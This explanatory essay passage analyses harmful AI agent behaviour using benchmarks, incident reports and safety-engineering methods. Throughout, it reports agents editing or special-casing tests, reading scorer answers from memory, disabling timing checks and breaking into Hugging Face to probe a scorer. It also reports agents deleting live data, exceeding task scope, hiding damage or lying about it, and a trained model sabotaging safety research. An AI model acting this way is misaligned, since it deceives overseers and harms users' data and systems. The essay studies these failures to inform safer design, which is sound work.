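Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a request whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. On average, the agents intended to do something undesirable in 80.8% of the tasks and did it in 41.3%. The rate of such intentions ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, intended harmful actions in 88.8% of tasks but carried them out in only 17.7%, probably because it lacked ability rather than because it was cautious. Another language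 model judged the runs, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 94% of the time in a sample of 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1.

Many of these tasks contain omitted hazards. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script in the current folder, saying that it organises files, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guess from the names, run one without reading it, and delete all the files. Deleting the files does not help them fulfil the request.

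But the collection also includes tasks of a different kind. In one, a user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full permission to read, change and run them. The agent can't follow this instruction as written without exposing the files, and it would have no reason to expose them if it hadn't been given the instruction. By both tests, the instruction rewards the harm, even though the user just made a mistake. The 80.8% therefore can't be used as a rate of omitted hazards.

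*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled test, with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against this list. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage exceeds its authority if it also comments on the company's internal ticket.

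Eleven models each attempted every task once, and they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. Ambiguous requests accounted for much of this. For example, if Alice has sent two emails with the same subject and the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's email", the agent should ask which one. The system's instructions required this, but the models acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. Among unambiguous tasks that the agent completed, the rate of unauthorised changes was 4.1%.

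The differences between models suggest that these changes are mostly omitted hazards. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the user's goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in only 7.5%. If such changes were a good way to complete tasks, we would expect DeepSeek V3.2 to have completed more tasks. However, the test counts any unauthorised change as damage, even though some users would welcome the extra comment on the ticket.

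### Success with the harm included

The highest recent rate for a similar failure comes from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues started with 200 harmless tasks that required an agent to write a shell script, a short program of system commands. An AI model changed each request slightly, either leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a program to detect a particular harm. A comparatively weak agent then tried the altered task. If the agent didn't both complete the task and cause the harm, the model revised the request and the detector, for up to five attempts in all. This process produced 1,046 cases in which the agent did both, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that two AI judges rated most highly.

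They then tested four stronger agents that had no part in building the collection. These agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task and also caused the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, at 72.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol least often, at 50.7%.

In one task, a user wanted a script that would add the contents of one file to another, number the lines, and not add the same text twice if run again. An agent met the last requirement by having the script empty the source file after copying the text. The script worked, but it destroyed a file the user had never asked it to change.

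Emptying the file was an omitted hazard, because the agent didn't need to do it to pass. It could have passed just as easily by writing a script that checked whether the text was already there. The case is a little like smashing the vase in the doorway, since emptying the file did help the agent pass.

The overall results support the same conclusion for many of the other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44.7% of them without causing the harm, so at least that share must have a safe solution that earns full marks. The rest may or may not have one. The harms themselves are also in some doubt, because human reviewers checked a sample of 25 of the chosen tasks and judged 16% invalid.

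A coding agent can also do damage by failing to look before it acts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that the most common fault in its tests was failing to read, or misreading, files that the agent needed to understand first. Agents made unintended changes to the body of a program in up to 59.33% of coding cases, while still appearing to complete their tasks. Skipping a check saves effort, as it does for the cleaning robot that hurries past the vase. But an agent that opens a file and misreads it saves no effort, so some of these faults come from incompetence.

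### Deleted databases

Agents have also destroyed data in real use. In July 2025, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when developers stop making changes. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

Those instructions make the case a poor example of an omitted hazard. The user had mentioned the danger, or at least forbidden the whole class of actions that led to it, so the written objective was adequate and the agent failed to follow it. Perhaps its training rewarded finished work and gave too little weight to orders to stop. That would be an omission in the training objective, which outsiders can't inspect. The agent may also have learned the wrong behavior from a good reward, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

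*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents and gives a root cause for each. In 25 of them, the agent acted on the wrong target, including a deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. In another 27, the agent went beyond the scope of its task, and in a further 27 it took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would have required. Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 incidents from real use, occurring in 32 of them. An agent gains nothing by deleting the wrong thing, so the 25 wrong-target cases are unlikely to involve perverse incentives. They could be omitted hazards or ordinary errors, depending on what the instructions said, which can't be determined from the root cause alone.

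Deletion can also result from a perverse incentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents handled files, and agents deleted something in 39% of them. One agent, trying to fix a missing file, removed the entire set of tools for building the program, which brought the task no closer to completion. But the paper also points out that users may not notice deleted code, especially when the error messages disappear with it. If a user asks an agent to get rid of errors, deleting the faulty feature is a quick way to satisfy the request. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer who complained that an AI assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". A record of a deleted file may therefore not be enough to tell whether the agent had anything to gain by deleting it.

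### Passing impossible tests

Zhong and colleagues designed their benchmark so that an agent could pass only by cheating. They took programming tasks from two established collections and altered the tests that check the finished program so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, an altered test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. The researchers instructed agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

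GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, when the researchers changed one expected answer, and 54% when they added tests that contradicted each other. On shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests, although they had been told not to. Others wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the answer it required, or that redefined "equals" so that any answer would count as correct.

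The score test gives an unusually clear result here, because an agent that couldn't cheat would score zero. The existence test gives the same result, because an agent would have had no reason to make a prime-number function reject 7 if a person had judged the programs against the specification.

The user's wording affected how often agents cheated. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. With two looser prompts, both models cheated in more than 85% of tasks. One of these prompts told the agent only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. It didn't mention passing the tests, so the pressure to pass didn't come from the prompt, although the agents received feedback whenever a submission failed.

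### Cheating on tests that were possible

Agents also cheat when an honest solution exists. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

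An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests cheating was more common on RE-Bench because agents could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

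The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so, as METR points out, it couldn't have known it was cheating. o3 often seemed to know it was cheating. After it produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented a task as part of scientific research with real consequences. METR pays people for good scores on the same tasks but knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

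More recent models behave similarly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 difficult repair tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. Software projects normally keep a full history of their code, which can include the developers' eventual repair if the tester doesn't remove it. Gui removed the later history and blocked internet access, but nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. The agents usually tried to solve the task themselves first and started searching when they got stuck.

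Some of that searching may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes looking through installed packages outside the project, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. METR had similar difficulty classifying agents' attempts to read answers that weren't there. It counted these attempts as cheating because they looked like a habit from training.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

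When an agent cheats on a test, part of the harm is that nobody can tell what it can do. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
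|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these three numbers robust.

The measurements show that cheating could raise the score a great deal, but not by how much. The 270-hour figure counts the runs in which the model cheated as successes, and the 11.3-hour figure counts them as failures. If cheating had been impossible, some of those runs might have succeeded honestly, so the gap between the two figures isn't the result of the score test. Excluding those runs doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. To measure the effect of cheating, METR would have to run the same tasks again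 with the loopholes closed.

### Where did the incentive come from?

The score test should be applied to a model's training, rather than to an evaluation alone. METR explains that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so its behaviour there is evidence of what earned reward in training, where the tasks were presumably similar. Gui's agents searched for answers that weren't on the computer. The search couldn't have improved their scores, so by the score test, that evaluation alone contains no perverse incentive. Gui also regards the searching as a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, but confirming it would require access to those environments.

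Researchers at Anthropic had that access. In the November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to have better aims than it did.

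The cheating in this study is a standard case of a perverse incentive, but the sabotage is harder to classify. It earned no reward in training, so making it impossible wouldn't have lowered the model's best training score. But it appeared because the reward had taught the model to cheat, and a sound reward would probably have prevented it. The sabotage therefore belongs with the lead pollution from petrol in the four-cell table. A perverse incentive can apparently lead to further harms that earn no reward.

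### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents participated. The evaluation's designers had unintentionally given impossible tasks to many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

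The attempt to deceive the scorer is clearly a case of perverse incentives. The evaluation rewarded deception because an honest agent given an impossible task would score zero, as in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark.

The break-in is a separate harm, and the result of the score test depends on whether we consider the scorer the agents expected or the real one. The agents' reasoning indicated that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their results, so they thought they needed to know more about it. If they had been right, losing access to Hugging Face would have lowered their best achievable score. But METR understands that OpenAI hadn't included this check and that the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had, so the break-in did not raise the best achievable score with the real scorer.

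The agents' expectation is a better guide to their behaviour, because an agent can act only on the score it expects. If we go by that expectation, the break-in fits best in the same cell as the vase in the doorway and power-seeking. Information about a scorer and access to other people's computers would be useful in almost any automatically scored test, so giving the agents a different task of this kind would not have removed the danger. The score also left out damage to outsiders, so the break-in was a hazard that the objective omitted and that the agents had a reason to cause.

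### How common is each kind?

The published rates differ enormously, largely because researchers chose their tasks in different ways.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | Undesirable action carried out | 41.3% | Refined in trials until they reliably produced the behaviour |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Unauthorised change in a completed, unambiguous task | 4.1% | Each built around a trap |
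| Chen and colleagues | Task completed and harm caused | 58.2% | Kept because a weaker agent had already caused the harm |
| METR, on o3 | Cheating on HCAST | 0.7% | General tests of ability |
| Zhong and colleagues, on GPT-5 | Cheating on SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer | 76% | Impossible without cheating |

The first three rows mostly concern omitted hazards and the last two concern perverse incentives. Either class can look more common, depending on which rows one compares. The 4.1% and 0.7% come from the least selective counts, but even these involve different models, kinds of work and definitions of failure. The office tasks also contained deliberate traps, while METR had tried to make its tasks resistant to cheating.

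Trends over time have a similar weakness. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that reward hacking on five sets of agent tasks generally increased with successive models, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rates depend partly on which loopholes each task contains, so the paper treats the increase as a result on those tests and not as a measure of the models' character.

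Incident reports avoid artificial tasks but have their own biases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, all of which involve agents deliberately acting against a user's intentions. It therefore leaves out cases where an agent destroys something only because the user forgot to mention it. METR also took 18 of the cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 successful cheats. Both choices bias the list towards perverse incentives.

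Reports from users probably have the opposite bias, because people notice a missing database sooner than a program that passes its tests only because the agent cheated. The agent often doesn't point out the damage. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and made false claims about what had happened in another 11%.

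The largest of these collections doesn't settle the question. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses 547 confirmed failures that users had reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The most consequential failures happened during ordinary work, without an attack. The causes included agents' poor grasp of their surroundings, which sounds like a source of omitted hazards, and a tendency to put the appearance of success ahead of correct work, which sounds more like a perverse incentive. But the paper sorts failures by type, contributing factors and effects, and these categories don't correspond to the two classes. For example, an agent might give a false appearance of success because its training rewarded this or because it misread the result.

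A fairer comparison would give the same agents a large sample of ordinary tasks and check every run for both unauthorised changes and cheating. The results would still depend on the software around the model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found that the same models behaved very differently when connected to different tools.

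## How can a designer guard against dangers nobody has listed?

Designers can't penalize a danger they haven't thought of, but they can search for dangers methodically before the system runs, or build a system that is cautious about anything its objective leaves out. Engineers have mostly relied on searching, while AI researchers have worked more on caution because an agent may encounter situations its designers never saw.

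### Hazard and operability studies

In the 1960s, engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a plant into short sections, such as the pipe between two tanks, and writes down what each section is supposed to do. It then combines a fixed list of guide words with properties such as flow, pressure and composition to describe possible deviations. For example, "no" and "flow" make "no flow", which a blocked pipe could cause. For each combination, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would happen next and whether anything would prevent it.

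A tube well is a very simple process line, in which groundwater rises through a pipe to a hand pump. If engineers had studied one this way before drilling in Bangladesh, part of their worksheet might have looked like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water reaches the pump | Worn seal | Villagers go back to the pond |
| Less | The flow is weak | Water table falls in the dry season | Some villagers go back to the pond |
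| Reverse | Water runs down into the well | Flooding around the pipe | Bacteria enter the well |
| As well as | Something else comes up with the water | Minerals dissolve out of the sediment | Depends on the mineral |
| Other than | Water comes from a different layer | Cracked pipe | Nobody knows what is in the water |

The "as well as" row leads to arsenic only if someone on the team can answer the question, so a chemist would have helped more than another guide word. Engineers who weren't looking for arsenic might have written down salt and iron, noted that villagers would taste them, and moved on.

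In a HAZOP, the team looks for departures from what the designers intended, so the method is weaker at finding harm that happens when everything works. An engine running on leaded petrol sends lead out of the exhaust as designed. No guide word will lead the team to this hazard unless they have written down that the exhaust should be harmless.

### Starting from the losses

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next, they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. They examine each command in the diagram for ways it could be unsafe, and finally ask why a controller might give an unsafe command.

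Suppose a company lets a coding agent manage its customer database. The loss is that customers' records disappear, and the hazard is that the agent can delete the only copy. A designer using STPA considers four ways the "delete" command could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The agent leaves a corrupted record in place, and the error spreads to the good copies |
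| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The agent deletes live records during a code freeze |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old records before it has finished copying them |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent deletes the right records and carries on into the next ones |

The analysts then look for reasons the agent might delete live records. For example, it might mistake the live database for the test copy because their names are similar. The company could give them very different names, and could also make the database block deletions during a freeze. Neither repair changes the agent's objective, and the block works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

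STPA can identify harm caused by a system even when every part works, but only if somebody has listed the loss. Petrol engineers who listed only damage to engines would have missed the poisoning of people near roads, which their original objective also omitted. The analysis would have led them to the exhaust if they had included that poisoning as a loss.

### How many hazards does an analysis catch?

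Nobody knows how many hazards a real system has, so researchers can't calculate what fraction of them a method finds. They can compare methods with each other, or compare a method's findings with past accidents. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that in such comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. But Leveson developed STPA, and a longer list of causes isn't necessarily more useful.

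Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) found less difference when they applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, an older method for examining how each component could fail, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The two methods gave similar results, but the study covered only one system, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show what both methods had missed.

One way to estimate the missing share comes from ecologists, who count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. If two teams working separately find n₁ and n₂ hazards, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

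N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For example, if one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30 and they have 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain. The calculation assumes that a team is no more likely to find a hazard if the other team found it. Real teams tend to notice the same obvious hazards and share the same gaps in knowledge, which makes the estimate too low. If neither team has a chemist, for instance, their lists could be almost identical and both omit the arsenic.

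### Penalising irreversible change

An impact penalty subtracts points from an agent's score when the agent changes the world more than its task needs, so the designer doesn't have to list every vase, wall and electrical socket. Most of the basic designs date from before 2020, and researchers tested them in tiny grid worlds, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

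r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far apart the two states are. The designer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. Walking into a vase saves the agent a little time, while making an omelette requires breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

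A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can ever get there and 0 if it can't.

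Suppose a robot can stand in two places in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken. That makes four states. Breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, so d is again 0.5, and breaking both puts six out of reach, so d is 0.75. The penalty now increases with the damage, although breaking the second vase adds less than breaking the first.

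This penalty can protect against an omitted hazard without removing a perverse incentive. In the earlier example of the cleaning robot, careful plan A scored 10 and hurried plan B scored 11 but broke a vase. With one vase and β = 4, the penalty lowers plan B's score to 9, so plan A now ranks higher even though nobody has mentioned vases. But plan C, in which the robot spills things and mops them up, still scores 30. Mopping reverses the spills, so no state is lost and the penalty is zero.

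Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea on the box puzzle from AI Safety Gridworlds. Agents with no penalty, or with the simple measure, pushed the box into the corner. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route that left the box recoverable.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that a designer will notice mistakes and correct the reward. But the correction is useless if the agent has already broken equipment it needs to earn the corrected reward. Their method, attainable utility preservation, therefore makes an agent keep its ability to pursue other goals. The designer doesn't need to know the right goal, because actions that interfere with many goals will probably interfere with the right one too.

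The agent receives a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its main reward R. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most it could earn on auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward alone. Let ∅ be doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and after doing nothing the agent could earn 10, 8 and 6, a total of 24. After smashing a vase it could earn 10, 2 and 6. The penalty is 6, or 0.25 after dividing by 24. This is multiplied by λ, so with λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, smashing the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17. If the shortcut adds 0.1 to the reward, the agent goes around the vase. With λ = 0.3 the reduction is only 0.075, so the agent smashes it.

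The designer also has to choose the baseline for measuring the agent's effects. Comparing the world with its starting state penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing it with a world where the agent never acted avoids this, but both baselines can give the agent new incentives to misbehave. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Because some effects take time to appear, their planning agent also predicts both futures several steps ahead.

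The agents were tested in five small worlds. Three tests checked whether an agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off switch. The other two checked whether the penalty itself would cause bad behaviour. In one, an agent could save a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, and in the other it could block a pallet that was supposed to reach someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
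|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, learned by trial and error | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The auxiliary rewards were random, and in the crate world five of them were enough. This is good evidence for the central idea, at least in worlds this small. However, the planning agent had a perfect model of its surroundings, and the agent that learned without one failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains in ability as well as losses. These two design choices may therefore matter more than whether the penalty measures reachable states or attainable rewards.

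Impact penalties have been hard to use outside grid worlds. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every state with every other. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for measuring impact in some situations. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

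Recent work keeps parts of the old design. The method in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares each action with doing nothing at that step, but penalises only changes for the worse. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from other overseers, such as smaller AI models. They also adjust λ as the agent works, raising it after harm and lowering it after safe actions. In tests on software repair and text games, the violation rate stayed close to the chosen target. But this adjustment requires someone to recognise the harm after each action, so it protects less against slow or unfamiliar dangers.

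### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can also be cautious about what its designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives through it.

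Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. If she chose it because it worked well in her tests, it reveals what she wants in places like those, but not elsewhere. Let w be a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights on dirt, grass, lava and so on. The probability of w, given Alice's reward and her test map, is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

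P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses on the test map when it follows Alice's reward, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were correct. β represents how skilled Alice is at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that would make any written reward look good. The test map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

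Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes 8 steps over dirt. The robot considers three equally likely values for lava.

| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 12 |
| 0 | 15 | 12 |
| +5 | 20 | 12 |
| Average | 13.3 | 12 |
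| Worst case | 5 | 12 |

A robot that maximises its average score crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst case, and it went around. In their simulations it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no sensor that identified lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could classify lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference became harder, because it had to find a reward that fitted behaviour planned on the sorted map and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

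Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst would also avoid pleasant surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. Krakovna and colleagues note a different problem: the method relies on the written reward being correct in the places where the designer tested it. If a vase stood in Alice's test room and she forgot to penalise breaking it, the robot would conclude that she didn't mind.

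The method also assumes that the designer understands how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. If the user mixes up the switches, any reward that looks right to the user will lead the machine to the unsafe state, so no single "true" reward is correct both in the user's picture of the machine and in reality. They suggest that the agent work out which states the user expects it to reach or avoid, and ask when it isn't sure.

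### Asking and updating

Asking the user avoids some of the drawbacks of planning for the worst. If Alice's robot can ask about lava, it can also ask about the gold. But it must first recognise that it doesn't know something, and the user must know the answer. An engineer asked in the 1970s whether well water was safe might have confidently but wrongly said yes.

One reader of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* proposed a stricter rule for powerful systems. Before helping, a system should believe that the user wants the result and understands what it implies. If a user asked for the fusion generator, which could become a bomb, the system would keep talking with them until the consequences were clear. The rule makes the system responsible for raising the danger, so it works only if the system has noticed the danger.

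Designers can also change the objective as they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the proxy over time can improve results in their model. For example, the town that scores its roads and buses but not its boiler inspections has a true value of 5.89 when it spends 5 units of staff time on roads, 5 on buses and 2 on boilers. If the council now scores boilers instead of buses, the manager will move time from buses to boilers, and the true value will be 5.97 after one unit has moved. But the manager would eventually neglect the buses, so the council has to keep reviewing the score and checking what it omits.

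Updating works best when the damage is visible and reversible. An annual review would have caught the neglected boilers, but not arsenic poisoning that took 10 years to show on the skin. An impact penalty can help by making the agent keep more options open until the next review.

Current AI agents don't reliably ask for clarification, as the ambiguous office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* showed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports experiments that trained agents on examples of actions they must not take. When a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions had learned to ask, so punishing wrong guesses apparently doesn't teach an agent that it can ask. Earlier work had found that agents learn to handle vague requests from examples of good clarifying conversations.

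### Can language models infer what users leave out?

Unlike the robot in the lava example, which had no information about lava, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people consider dangerous, rude or private. It might use this common knowledge to fill the gaps in an instruction. If it did this well, designers would need to list far fewer dangers.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request had an unstated constraint. The constraints involved accessibility, privacy, catastrophic risks or the particular situation, and an agent could discover them by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

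Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed requests that looked simpler than they were, and another language model simulated the surroundings, so the result doesn't mean that models overlook half of all unstated constraints in ordinary use. A model could also score low because it explored too little, rather than because it judged poorly. But the result is a good reason not to count on a model to notice what a user forgot.

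It also concerns easier dangers than the ones in this section's title, because the testers had to think of every constraint in advance to score the answers. Common knowledge can supply what people know but don't say. But a model trained only on what water engineers wrote in the 1970s would probably have missed the arsenic, as they did.

### Wentworth and Shah on relying on users

Wentworth and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how far safety can depend on people asking the right questions. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth argues that powerful AI is valuable mainly for problems too complicated for people to understand, which are also the problems where people are least likely to know what could go wrong. He concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on the user asking about the right danger.

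Shah first replied that this was too obvious to be worth saying. Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on its lever. Telling pilots to be careful would have left the same chance of a mistake on every landing, while changing the lever dealt with the problem once. In Wentworth's comparison, the dice are rolled once if the designer handles a danger, but every time someone uses the system if users have to handle it.

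Shah found this clearer but thought the conclusion too strong. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for at least a few centuries, as people came to understand accidents and handled dangerous technology more carefully. People also check their work with tools, such as software that finds programming errors, and could use AI similarly. He accepted that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought people could do some of it until well after advanced AI arrived.

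Wentworth's argument assumes that the risk per use stays roughly constant, while Shah's assumes that it falls quickly enough for the total to remain small. If the risk of disaster is 1% every year, the chance of getting through 500 years without one is less than 1%. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a twentieth each year, the chance of never having a disaster is about 82%.

Shah gave no figures, but the safety record of commercial aviation supports his argument. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly since the 1950s, partly because investigators study each crash and airlines change their practices in response. This kind of learning works only if society notices the accidents, understands them and survives them. The harm from leaded petrol met these conditions poorly, and published plans for a garage-built bomb might not meet them at all, since nobody can take the plans back. Shah's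 argument is therefore stronger for frequent, limited accidents than for rare, irreversible dangers, where Wentworth's is stronger.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers whether a designer could avoid these problems by writing a good enough objective at the start. It covers objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. It assumes that the agent knows its environment completely and picks whatever maximises the written reward.

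The paper defines a catastrophe as any average result below a threshold chosen between two values. The higher one is the value people get from a system that knows nothing, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. The other is the much lower value they get when a highly capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, but if the threshold is near the higher value, it means people would have been better off with the untrained system.

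The main theorem gives the least information that a written reward r̂ must contain about the true reward r* to keep the average result at or above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

I is measured in bits. D is roughly the information needed to pick out one acceptable outcome, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome. The formula divides by p because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If the agent can't reach the first acceptable outcome on the list, it needs a second, and so on, so the list must contain about 1/p outcomes.

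Suppose one outcome in 100 is acceptable, an acceptable outcome is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. If the threshold is an average of 0.5, D is about 2.3 bits. If the agent can reach any given outcome with a chance of one in a million, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if acceptable outcomes are vastly rarer than one in 100.

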